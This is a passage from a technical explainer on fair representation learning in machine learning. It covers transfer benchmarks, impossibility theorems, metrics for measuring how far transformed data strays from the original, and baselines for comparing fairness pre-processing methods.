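|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census** | | | | |
| Income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Travel time to work | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
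| **Health** | | | | |
| Charlson index above 0 (proxy) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Metabolic condition | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| Neurological condition | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Joint condition | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| Miscellaneous condition | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

The Charlson index summarises a patient's other illnesses and estimates the risk of death.

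The table shows that even if the representation were the true proxy label, a single bit, it would not improve accuracy on five of the eight transfer tasks. For weeks worked, predicting the same value as the bit would be right 54.5% of the time and predicting the opposite 45.5%, but always predicting the more common label would be right 73.0% of the time. Ignoring the bit would also be best for travel time and for three of the four medical conditions.

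Pouget and colleagues treat a match of 50% as a sign that two labels are independent, but this holds only if at least one of the labels is evenly split. Given how common each label is, the miscellaneous condition and its proxy would match about 46% or 54% of the time if they were independent. These two labels are therefore weakly related, which does not change the main findings.

The researchers tested five methods, including FARE, fair normalising flows and Kim and colleagues' method. They trained each encoder on the proxy task with many different settings and no reconstruction term. For each task, they then trained a small neural network on the representation five times, with no fairness penalty, and reported the average accuracy and the largest gap.

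All five methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the proxy and much worse on weakly related ones. On the Health data, some of the representations meant to be fair produced larger gaps than the untreated model. One possible reason is that the encoder removed most of the information about a medical condition but left some about age, so the classifier relied more on age. A valid certificate below the untreated model's gap would have ruled out these larger gaps. On the census data, though, the untreated gaps are only 0.054 to 0.066, so a certificate would have to be very tight to be useful.

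FARE achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on every task when it was trained directly on that task's transfer label, so the weakly related tasks were not inherently too hard. The encoders trained on the proxy had discarded information that was in the original data.

The ranking of the methods also varied by task. FARE was the best overall on the proxy tasks, but Kim and colleagues' method did as well or slightly better on some other tasks, such as travel time. Two of TransFair's creators also developed FARE, so the benchmark was not designed to favor a competing method.

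Training the encoder to reconstruct the original record helped only sometimes. It made FARE considerably better on weakly related tasks and worse on closely related ones. For Kim and colleagues' method and for CVIB, a variational method, it brought small gains on tasks such as weeks worked, but the representations were still not good enough for the miscellaneous condition. The reconstruction term replaced the proxy term in these tests, so they don't show how well the two would work together, which Pouget and colleagues suggest trying. The reconstruction version of FARE also used between 200 and 12,800 cells, so it transferred better partly because it kept more detail, and in general it no longer had a certificate.

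TransFair covers only two datasets, one fairness measure and one kind of downstream model, but its method is easy to copy. A producer can withhold several columns from the encoder, including one nearly unrelated to the proxy label, and check how well a model predicts each of them from the representation.

### What no representation can guarantee

TransFair uses the same population for all of a dataset's tasks, but in practice a representation may also have to serve a different group of people. Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, proved that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population. Unless a representation treats everyone identically, some decision rule based on it has a parity gap above 0.9 in some population.

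This is because a representation that takes at least two values must give different values to some woman and some man. In a population where all the women have that woman's value and all the men have that man's, a rule that accepts only the man's value accepts every man and no women.

Real populations are rarely so extreme, but smaller changes can also widen the gap. In the three-cell example, the worst possible gap was 0.10. Suppose that at another branch, 60% of women and 30% of men fall into cell 1, and 10% of women and 40% of men fall into cell 3. With the same encoder, accepting only cell 1 now gives a gap of 0.30.

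Lechner and Ben-David illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This is a poor example, because group sizes alone don't affect parity, which compares rates within each group. Parity at the branch depends on whether the applicants from each group resemble the people from that group in the training data.

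The second main result concerns equalised odds and holds even if the population never changes. Suppose there are two prediction tasks whose labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, and that the groups' base rates differ on at least one of them. Then no representation can meet all of these conditions:

- every decision rule based on it satisfies equalised odds on the first task
- every decision rule based on it satisfies equalised odds on the second task
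- it allows perfect predictions on both tasks

To see why, let p be a group's base rate on the first task and q its base rate on the second. If perfect predictions are possible, one available rule is to use the first task's true label to make decisions on the second task. Equalised odds then requires this rule to accept the same share of each group among people whose second label is favourable (call it a), and the same share among the rest (b). Reversing the tasks gives two more shares, c and d, which must also be the same for both groups. So for each group

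p = aq + b(1 − q)

q = cp + d(1 − p)

Unless the two labels always agree or always disagree, these equations have only one solution, so both groups must have the same p and the same q. This contradicts the assumption that their base rates differ.

The theorem applies under strict conditions, since fairness must hold even if a malicious consumer uses the representation for another purpose, such as granting loans according to predicted length of employment. If a consumer instead made perfect predictions for the intended task, they would make no errors in either group, so equalised odds would hold automatically. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy and exact fairness. How much unfairness is unavoidable when predictions are only fairly good is a question Lechner and Ben-David leave for future research.

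Many earlier papers report success in learning fair representations, which seems to contradict these results. However, those methods assume, often without stating it, that the producer has data from the population about which decisions will be made. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) gave this explanation in the first version of *Impossibility results for fair representations*. They accept that parity is achievable when the population is known and fixed, but doubt that this is common, because applicants differ between banks, branches and years. FARE's certificate is likewise limited to the population from which the producer drew the sample, although it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Anyone who publishes such a guarantee should therefore state the population and period it covers, and repeat the leakage test when the applicants change.

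Combining a representation with other data can also break a fairness guarantee. Lechner and Ben-David proved that a set of features and an additional feature can each be perfectly fair alone but allow the greatest possible unfairness together. Suppose one column is a random bit, and another repeats that bit for women and reverses it for men. Each column has equal numbers of 0s and 1s in both groups, so neither predicts sex by itself. Together they identify everyone's sex. A bank that adds its own columns to the producer's data therefore needs to run a new leakage test on the combined table.

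### When accuracy for each group is the goal

In medical diagnosis, a hospital usually wants the most accurate predictions possible for every group, and equal rates across groups are of little use if they come from missing more cases. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) examine whether fair representations can help in such settings in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*.

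They divide the information in a record into two parts. In a photograph of a skin lesion, one part is the lesion itself and the other is the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion is known. They then define two properties:

- A fair representation is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used.
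- It is harmless if it keeps everything in the record that helps predict the label in the test data.

They proved that a representation can't be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution. An ordinary model uses skin colour only if it helps predict the label in the training data. If it does, it also helps on test data from the same distribution, so removing it loses useful information. If it doesn't help, the model ignores it and there is nothing to remove.

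The proof assumes an ideal model that has unlimited data and uses only relevant information. The result then follows almost directly from the definitions. The result covers any cause of bias, but unlike Zhao and Gordon's bound, it doesn't show how large the loss will be. The experiments are more informative about that.

Jones and colleagues compared ordinary training with an adversarial method on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They repeated the comparison with a method that removes group information separately within each label, for a total of 660 training runs. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the adversarial method was never clearly more accurate than ordinary training for either group, and was sometimes much less accurate.

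They then added bias to one group's training data and tested the models on the original, unaltered data. There were three kinds of bias.

| Bias added to the training data | Did the adversarial method help? |
|---|---|
| Presentation: the disease looks different in one group (altered images) | Yes, for the disadvantaged group, when group membership was easy to tell from the images |
| Prevalence: the disease is more or less common in one group (removed records) | Little or not at all |
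| Annotation: one group has wrong labels (changed labels) | Little or not at all |

Across all three kinds of bias, the adversarial method did better where group membership was easier to tell from the images (Kendall correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 for the two groups). Where it was hard to tell, the method made predictions considerably worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that signs of disease and group membership are harder to separate in those images, so removing the signs of group membership also damages the signs of disease.

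The result for wrong labels is especially relevant to a team that hopes a fair representation will correct biased records. It agrees with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which most of the improvement came from estimating the true labels rather than from the representation. The evidence is limited because the researchers added the bias artificially and treated the original datasets as unbiased. As they note, a real test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and a team that had unbiased data could train on it.

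None of this shows that fair representations fail to produce parity, which they were developed to do. An organisation that wants equal rates may accept some loss of accuracy. A hospital that wants fewer missed cases in every group should start with an ordinary model and use a fair representation only if it has specific evidence that the training data contains a bias that will be absent in use.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

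Recent methods are designed to make representations more reusable, but there is still little evidence that they work on new prediction tasks. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) learns a representation from records, labels and sensitive attributes, freezes it, and then trains a separate predictor on it. "Sufficient" in the statistical sense means that the representation keeps all the record's information about the label, but such a representation can still be useless for predicting a different label. In the published algorithm, the second step predicts the same label as the first, so the one-bit argument still applies.

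Like FARE, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) aims for a limit on unfairness that holds with high confidence, and it also aims to let the producer set the level. Such a guarantee would make a representation safer to share, but a representation that is the same for everyone would also satisfy it, so the producer also has to show that the representation is useful for several tasks.

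*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes FairTFM, a fair version of a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a large network trained in advance on many tables, which can then process a new table without further training. FairTFM produces representations in a single pass, whereas the 2013 method has to learn new prototypes for each task. FairTFM therefore avoids the search for weights and starting points that makes the 2013 method fragile.

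The researchers compared FairTFM with the 2013 method, with the untreated features, and with a method that removes only linear correlations with the sensitive attribute. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on each version of income data from Alabama. FairTFM offered a competitive balance of fairness and accuracy with all three models. The linear method worked best with logistic regression, as one would expect, since the other two models can still use non-linear traces of group membership.

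The experiment's three tasks all came from the same income dataset and differed in the sensitive attribute (sex, race or age). It therefore supports the claim that FairTFM can adapt to a new sensitive attribute without retraining. To show that its representations also transfer to new predictions, the researchers would have to keep the sensitive attribute fixed and change the label, as TransFair does.

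## Measuring how far the transformed data is from the original

A team can catch most serious pre-processing failures by comparing the transformed table with the original before training a model. The measures for this comparison come mainly from research on synthetic tabular data (artificial records that stand in for real ones). *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) gives formulas for dozens of these measures.

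One advantage of fairness pre-processing over synthetic data is that most transformed records still belong to a known person, so a team that keeps an identifier on every row can compare each person's old and new values.

The checks below start with the labels, then move to single features and the relations between features. Labels come first because they are the quickest to examine and a collapse is immediately visible in them. The team should run each check within every group as well as overall. It can estimate the distance that chance alone would produce by splitting the original data into two random halves and measuring the distance between them.

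### Why fairness scores cannot measure fidelity

The statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio each describe a single dataset, so they don't measure how far the transformed data is from the original. Data can get a perfect result on both metrics and still be useless. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of assigning every applicant the maximum exam score, which removes the gap between groups but means the score no longer helps to identify qualified applicants.

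Damage to the data often improves its fairness scores. Suppose a program replaces a random share r of all labels with new ones drawn at the overall base rate. The replaced labels have the same expected rate in both groups, so

new gap = (1 − r) × old gap

Randomising half of the labels therefore halves the gap.

In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) generated synthetic tables and blocked the paths through which a sensitive attribute could influence the outcome. For comparison, they scrambled labels until training on them lowered a model's AUC by as much as the blocking had. In a study of 11 datasets, with their most useful generator, scrambling narrowed the parity gap by 98% as much as the strictest form of blocking did. Nearly all of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore have come from making the data less informative.

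### Labels

1. Compare the base rate before and after, overall and in each group.
2. Tabulate old labels against new ones, separately for each group.
3. Calculate the share of labels changed in each group and in each direction.
4. Check whether the changed cases were borderline.

In an invented dataset of 100 women and 100 men, 40 women and 60 men have good credit, so the parity difference is −0.20. Method A removes this difference by changing as few labels as it can while keeping the total number of good labels fixed. Method B ignores the old labels and assigns good credit to a random half of each group.

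| | Records | Changed by A | Changed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, good to bad | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Women, bad to good | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Men, good to bad | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Men, bad to good | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| All changes | 200 | 20 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
| Women with good credit afterwards | | 50 | 50 |
| Men with good credit afterwards | | 50 | 50 |

Both methods reach a parity difference of 0 and leave the overall base rate at 0.5. The first check can't distinguish them because opposite changes within a group cancel out. The second and third checks show that method B has destroyed the labels.

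The share of unchanged labels can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E = b × b′ + (1 − b) × (1 − b′)

A is the share of labels that stayed the same, b and b′ are the old and new base rates, and E is the agreement expected if the new labels were independent of the old ones. Kappa is 1 if no labels changed and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Method A scores (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, and method B scores 0.

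Learned fair representations gave every borrower in the German credit data a good credit label. This left 70% of the labels unchanged, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0. On COMPAS, the published label counts imply a kappa of at most 0.05.

Neither kappa nor the table shows whether method A chose the right ten women. For that, the team can train an ensemble, a collection of models that each vote on a label. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, use the following margin to find labels that may be wrong:

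margin = (2 × votes for the recorded label − all votes) / all votes

If 55 of 100 models predict a woman's recorded label, her margin is 0.10 and she is a borderline case. If 95 do, her margin is 0.90, and changing her label contradicts nearly all the evidence in her features. A negative margin means most models predict a different label from the recorded one. Each model should be used only on people outside its training data, since it may have memorised the labels it was trained on.

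Like a comparison with nearest neighbours, the margin can miss systematic bias, because an ensemble trained on biased labels learns the bias too. A strongly negative margin also doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because some people with excellent records default.

Reweighing changes no labels, so it passes all four checks. The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weights w count the records:

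effective size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For German Credit, the 1,000 weighted records estimate an average about as precisely as 995 equally weighted ones would. For Adult, the 48,842 weighted records are equivalent to about 45,600. Neither loss is large, though a group with few records can lose a bigger share.

### Single features

For a column of categories, the usual measure is the total variation distance:

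TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of original and transformed records with the value x. The distance runs from 0 for identical columns to 1 for columns with no values in common. If the share of records listing the occupation as "sales" falls from 30% to 20%, and the share listing "clerical" rises by 10 percentage points, the distance is 0.10.

Total variation ignores how far apart two values are, so it suits numbers badly. Moving everyone's savings by one mark could give a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values have to move:

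W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F(x) and G(x) are the shares of old and new values that are at most x. For two columns of equal length, W is the average absolute difference between values in the same position after sorting both columns. It has the same units as the feature, so the team should divide it by the feature's original standard deviation before comparing columns.

The savings example from the disparate impact remover shows why the distance within each group matters. Full repair changed the ten people's savings by 3 on average, and W is 3 among women and 3 among men. But W is 1.4 for all ten people together, because women's values rose into the range that men's values had left.

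If the program shuffles the savings column within a group, so that everyone gets someone else's savings, both distances are still 0. The team should therefore also compare each person's values before and after the change, and report the share of values that changed and the average size of the changes.

*FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) reports both a distance and the share of values changed. Its method finds the feature values that make a model most sensitive to group membership and replaces them with values from a similar person in the other group who has the same label. The table compares it with two other methods on COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The correlation remover, a Fairlearn tool, removes the part of each feature that is linearly related to the sensitive attribute.

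| | Average Wasserstein distance | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation remover | 0.0189 | 92% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.0387 | 6.5% |
| FairSHAP | 0.0025 | 1.1% |

The correlation remover changed fourteen times as many values as the disparate impact remover but moved the distributions about half as far. Many small edits and a few large ones harm data in different ways, so neither measure is enough alone. The distances also varied a lot (the standard deviation for the disparate impact remover was 0.064), so the order of the first two methods is uncertain.

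The last check on single features is for values that can't occur, such as a negative age, 13.5 completed years of schooling or an unknown category code. The team should count these in the original data too, because real records contain errors.

### Relations between features

A transformation can preserve every column and still destroy the links between them. For two numerical features i and j, the simplest measure is the change in their correlation ρ, averaged over all pairs of the D features:

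correlation difference = [2 / (D(D − 1))] Σ |ρᵢⱼ(old) − ρᵢⱼ(new)|, summed over pairs with i < j

For categories, *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) gives the total variation distance between two-way tables:

½ Σₐ Σᵦ |R(a, b) − S(a, b)|

R(a, b) and S(a, b) are the shares of old and new records that have value a in one column and value b in the other. If one column has categories and the other has numbers, the team can first group the numbers into bands. SDMetrics, a software library that *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses for its evaluation, calculates measures of this kind for whole tables.

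An average over all pairs of columns can hide damage to the pairs that matter most, those that include the label. Golob and colleagues found that their strictest fairness step raised the average two-way distance by only 0.003, while the AUC of models trained on the data fell by about 0.16. One likely reason is that most pairs don't include the label. In a table with 14 features and a label, only 14 of the 105 pairs do. If the distance for each of those 14 pairs rises by 0.02 and the rest stay the same, the average rises by less than 0.003.

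The team should therefore report an average for each of three kinds of pairs. Correlations that involve the sensitive attribute should change, since the method is often meant to weaken them. The team should look most closely at correlations that involve the label. Correlations between other features should change little, and the team should measure them within each group, because removing a difference between women and men also changes correlations in the pooled data.

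Pairwise measures miss patterns that involve three or more columns. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a measure that averages the total variation distance over combinations of up to five columns. But with many columns, most combinations of values are so rare that the distance mostly reflects chance differences.

*CausalPre* (2025) compares fairness pre-processing methods by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the processed data:

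KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

On the Adult dataset, the paper's own method cut this divergence by more than half compared with one earlier method and by more than 70% compared with another. The divergence becomes infinite if a combination of values in the original data is missing from the new data, so in practice the software has to smooth the counts, and the result depends partly on the smoothing.

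#### Forbidden combinations

Two possible values can be impossible together, as when a 20-year-old has 15 years of work experience. The constraint violation rate is

CVR = records that break at least one rule / all records

Someone who knows the field has to write the rules, and the violation rate covers only the rules that person thought of. The team can also list combinations of values that are common in the new data but absent from the old. Some will be real but rare, so a person has to review them. A low violation rate is not enough to show that the new data is close to the original, because a table that repeats one plausible record 1,000 times breaks no rules.

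#### Distinct records and coverage

Counting distinct records before and after the transformation detects such repetition, but it can miss records that have become nearly identical if the values have many decimal places. Learned fair representations can give 1,000 people 1,000 reconstructions that differ only in the fifth decimal place, so the team should round the new values to the precision of the original data before counting.

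Coverage, a measure from synthetic-data research, handles near-copies better:

coverage = share of original records with a new record closer than their k-th nearest original neighbour

If all the new records cluster around one typical person, coverage is close to 0, but α-precision, the share of new records that fall in the typical region of the original data, is close to 1. Coverage depends on how the features are scaled. It also fails on coarse data, where a record may have k exact copies. Its k-th neighbour is then at distance 0, so no new record can be closer.

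#### Effective dimension

The effective dimension estimates how many independent directions the records vary in. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on as the variances along the principal components, one common version is

effective dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Eighteen unrelated columns with equal variance give a value of 18. If three components hold all the variance, the value is at most 3. After an early AIF360 run on Adult, three components held practically all of the variance.

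The team should scale both tables by the original standard deviations. Otherwise, a column that has shrunk to almost nothing will count as much as it did before. The effective dimension does not measure a uniform loss of variety. If every value moves halfway to its column's average, the effective dimension stays the same but the total variance, Σ λᵢ, falls by three quarters, so the team should report both numbers.

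These last measures also work for representations that have no recognisable columns, whereas the single-feature checks do not.

### A classifier that tells old records from new

A two-sample test looks for any difference the earlier checks missed. The team labels original records 0 and transformed ones 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on records it has not seen. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) treats an accuracy near 0.5 as a sign that the two kinds of record are hard to distinguish. With equal numbers of each,

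total variation distance between the full tables ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A classifier accuracy of 0.60 implies a distance of at least about 0.20, allowing for sampling error. The classifier's most important features also show where the transformed data differs from the original.

As with leakage tests, a low accuracy may only mean that the classifier was weak. *TabDLM* (2026) uses the SDMetrics version of the test, which relies on logistic regression. Shuffling every column separately destroys all relations between the columns but leaves their averages unchanged, so a logistic regression on the raw columns can do no better than chance. A random forest can detect such changes. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which builds synthetic datasets for testing model fairness, uses a random forest and averages its accuracy over five runs.

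For fairness pre-processing, the test should be adjusted so that the old and new versions of a person's record go into the same part of the data, either training or testing. Otherwise, a flexible classifier may memorise the old version and misclassify an almost identical new one as old. This can push accuracy below 0.5 and hide a real difference elsewhere in the data.

When people swap complete records, only the order of the table changes, so even a perfect classifier can't detect the swap. Only the person-by-person checks can reveal it.

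### When the original labels were wrong

Staying close to the original labels is not desirable if those labels are biased. If staff wrongly recorded women as defaulters, a repaired dataset has to differ from the original in the share of women labelled as defaulters and in the relation between sex and credit. Stoian and colleagues make a similar point about features. If someone swapped a patient's minimum and maximum readings, correcting the mistake moves the data away from the original.

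But even when the labels are biased, impossible values, lost variety and weaker relationships between unaffected features should still count against the method, because label bias doesn't make a feature such as a borrower's age any less accurate. If the team thinks some features are biased too, it should name them and exclude only those from the comparison.

Label changes that the suspected bias can't explain also count against a method. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes bias by how often the disadvantaged group wrongly loses favourable labels and how often the other group wrongly gains them. Blum and Stangl assumed that only the first happens. If so, every correction should turn a woman's bad label into a good one, and the ten men whom method A demoted are all new errors. Wick and colleagues assumed that both happen equally often, which could justify demoting some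 men.

For the suspect labels themselves, the team should measure fidelity to the corrected target. This requires trustworthy labels for a random sample from each group, such as those from an independent review. The team then calculates two error rates for each group, before and after the transformation:

false favourable rate = people wrongly given the favourable label / people who should have the unfavourable one

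false unfavourable rate = people wrongly given the unfavourable label / people who should have the favourable one

Suppose a review of all 200 people in the invented dataset finds that ten women recorded as bad had repaid, and that every other label is right. Method A promoted ten women, including six of the mislabelled ones, so it corrected six errors and left four in place.

Method A also created 14 new errors by promoting four women who had defaulted and demoting ten men who had repaid. The number of wrong labels rose from 10 to 18, while the parity difference went to 0. Even if the method had promoted the right ten women, demoting the ten men would still have left 10 wrong labels.

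Oliveira e Silva and colleagues got almost the same result in an experiment with bank account applications. They started from labels they treated as correct and marked 20% of the legitimate applications from people aged 50 and over as fraud. The two age groups were about equal in size, so this made about 10% of all labels wrong. The table shows the share of legitimate applications still marked as fraud after each method, averaged over 50 settings.

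| | Aged 50 and over | Under 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20% | 0% | about 10% |
| Massaging | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Massaging halved the label errors in the older group but added about as many in the younger group as it removed. It equalised the groups without making the labels more accurate overall.

The same experiment shows why overall accuracy is not enough. When the researchers instead marked 20% of the older group's frauds as legitimate, both methods ended with 99.8% of all labels correct, yet about 19% of that group's frauds still had the wrong label. Fraud is so rare in this data that missing nearly all of the errors hardly affected overall accuracy.

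If the target is an imagined world without discrimination, no review can supply the correct labels. *What Is Fairness?* (2022), which uses the same fictitious world as Leininger and colleagues, says that data from this world is never available and that researchers have to approximate it. A team with this aim should report how far the transformed data is from the original, list the changes it intended, and avoid calling the new labels corrections.

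### Warning signs

The thresholds below are judgements, not published standards. Stoian and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper which argues that current fidelity and diversity measures are flawed and that the field needs measures whose absolute values can be interpreted.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Labels in any group | All the same |
| Overall base rate | Moves by more than 0.05 without a stated reason |
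| Number of labels changed | More than twice what massaging would need |
| Kappa | Below 0.6 |
| Margins of changed cases | Half or more above 0.5 |
| Wasserstein distance within a group | More than 0.25 standard deviations |
| Impossible values or combinations | Any that the original did not contain |
| Distinct records, after rounding | Fewer than half as many as before |
| Effective dimension or total variance | Falls by more than a quarter |
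| Two-sample test | Accuracy above 0.75 |

Identical labels throughout a group are a reason to reject the data, but if the team sees any of the other signs, it needs to find an explanation. For example, full repair of the savings column moves each group by 0.56 standard deviations, as the method is designed to do. The team then has to decide whether its reasons for distrusting the savings figures justify a change that large.

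## Training models on transformed data and choosing a method

A transformed dataset can look similar to the original and still produce a poor model, so a team has to check its usefulness by training models on it and testing them on untransformed records.

### Testing on untouched data

1. Split the original records into training, validation and test sets.
2. Fit the transformation on the training set alone.
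3. Train a model on the transformed training set, and choose its settings and cut-off on the validation set.
4. Measure accuracy and the gaps between groups on the test set, using the original labels.
5. Repeat all of this with at least 20 random seeds, and train a model on the original data with the same splits for comparison.

Reweighing and massaging leave features alone, so the test records need no change. If a method edits the training features, the team has to apply the same fitted mapping to the test features, just as a lender would have to do for each new applicant. The mapping must not use the test labels, since a new applicant has none. Skipping the mapping doesn't always cause an error. For example, the reconstructed features from learned fair representations have the same columns as the originals, so a model trained on them will accept raw records and make bad predictions without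 warning.

The test labels must stay unchanged. With learned fair representations, AIF360's main interface overwrites them, so the team has to copy the originals back. The table shows what can happen if it doesn't, using the label counts that Oldfield and colleagues published for that method and a model that gives everyone the same prediction.

| | Prediction for everyone | Accuracy on altered labels | Accuracy on original labels |
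|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Low income | 90.5% | 76.1% |
| COMPAS | New arrest | 96.9% | 47.0% |
| German Credit | Good credit | 100% | 70.0% |

The more uniform a method makes the labels, the easier they are to predict, so testing on altered labels gives better scores to the methods that distorted the labels most. Oldfield and colleagues trained models on the original and transformed versions of a dataset, holding out part of each for testing, but did not say whether the test labels were original or altered. This omission doesn't affect their results for reweighing, which changes no labels. If the original labels are themselves biased, the team should test on independently reviewed labels.

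Results should include failed runs, because averaging only the successful ones overrates an unreliable method. For example, when a transformation gives every training record the same label, some programs fail to train a classifier, and others return a constant prediction without an error message. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out failures, since even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

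### Baselines any method should beat

The simplest baseline predicts the more common label for everyone, so its statistical parity difference and its gaps in true and false positive rates are all 0.

Besides accuracy, many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of favourable predictions that are right) and recall (the share of favourable cases that the model finds). A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone can still get a high F1 score. Predicting good credit for everyone on German Credit gives 0.82, although predicting a low income for everyone on Adult gives 0. Balanced accuracy and AUC are safer, because both equal 0.5 for any constant prediction.

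Most methods fall somewhere between an ordinary model and a constant one, so they need a baseline for that range too. Fairea, which Max Hort and colleagues introduced in 2021, provides one. It takes an ordinary model's predictions, picks a random share r of them, and replaces those with the more common label. It does this for shares of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. On average,

new gap = (1 − r) × old gap

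new accuracy = (1 − r) × old accuracy + r × accuracy of the constant prediction

A fairness method has no advantage over randomly replacing predictions if it is less accurate at the same fairness gap. The code in maxhort's GitHub repository *Fairea* can also replace predictions with random labels or with the less common label.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, trained a small neural network on five datasets and applied several fairness methods with their default settings. Their results for the Adult dataset illustrate the comparison. The fourth column below is calculated from the two formulas.

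| Adult, by sex | Accuracy | Gap | Random replacement at the same gap | Share predicted high-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.806 | 0.260 | | 24.7% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.825 | 0.164 | 0.789 | 17.4% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.766 | 0.005 | 0.762 | 0.5% |
| Reject option classification | 0.728 | 0.055 | 0.771 | 39.3% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.769 | 15.1% |
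| Separate cut-off for each group | 0.793 | 0.005 | 0.762 | 16.7% |

The separate cut-offs beat random replacement by three percentage points. Equalised odds post-processing only matches random replacement, though it is designed to equalise error rates, not to achieve parity. Learned fair representations narrowly beat random replacement but predict a high income for only one person in 200, so beating it is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a method is useful.

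Reject option classification changes the predictions a model is least sure of, in favour of the disadvantaged group. It does worse than random replacement here largely because it predicts a high income for far too many people. Goethals and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one are unfair, because an organisation usually has a fixed number of loans or places to give out. They recommend comparing how well each method ranks people and setting the cut-offs afterwards. A team that knows its acceptance rate can also adjust every method to accept people at that rate before comparing accuracy.

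*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was probably the largest comparison using Fairea before 2026. It covered 17 methods, eight prediction tasks and seven types of model, with 50 repeats. Reweighing beat the baseline, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of cases. Learned fair representations caused a large loss of performance in 89% of scenarios, compared with 10% for reweighing. They had an average rank of 2 on statistical parity but 15 on the gap in error rates. Near-constant predictions would produce this pattern, because a constant prediction has an error gap equal to the difference in base rates, which is 19.5 points on Adult.

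### The 2026 benchmark

The most careful recent comparison is by Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, who tested eight methods from AIF360 on four datasets.

| | Records | Favourable outcome | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47,621 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | No reoffending | Race |
| ACSIncome, Utah, 2018 | 16,337 | Income above $38,000, the median | Sex |
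| BiasOnDemand | 30,000 | Artificial | Artificial |

BiasOnDemand is a program that generates data with a chosen kind and amount of bias. For each dataset, the researchers used 60% of the records for training, 20% for tuning the methods that adjust predictions, and 20% for testing. They trained boosted trees, random forests and logistic regressions, and repeated every experiment with 20 seeds. They always tested on real held-out records or, for BiasOnDemand, on records from the original generated data.

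They ran each method on the original training data and again on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what is published. Under a privacy budget ε, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The 12 budgets ranged from 0.05, where this factor is 1.05, to 20, where the formal guarantee is very weak. The main generator, AIM, adds noise to selected summary tables of the real data and then draws artificial records that fit them.

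Of the three pre-processing methods, learned fair representations reached the smallest gaps, often close to 0 at every privacy budget, but they also lost the most accuracy and F1. Their results varied so much between seeds that Angelozzi and Arcolezi left out the error bars to keep the charts readable. On some COMPAS runs, one of the two labels vanished after the transformation, the same collapse that Oldfield and colleagues found, and no model could be trained.

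Reweighing gave the most consistent results of the three methods. It narrowed the gap in favourable predictions with a moderate loss of accuracy, but had less effect on the gap in true positive rates. The disparate impact remover changed almost nothing, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute to their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the method's assumptions. One likely problem is that the method ranks values, but they coded categories such as occupation as arbitrary integers, whose order is meaningless.

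Methods that adjust a trained model's predictions did best overall, especially reject option classification and equalised odds post-processing. Exponentiated gradient, which penalises violations of a fairness constraint during training, kept accuracy close to that of an untreated model but narrowed the gaps less. Grid search over penalties, the other method that acts during training, made little difference.

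The paper shows the results for individual methods only in charts, but it gives numbers for the methods as a whole. This table compares models trained on AIM's synthetic data with and without a fairness method.

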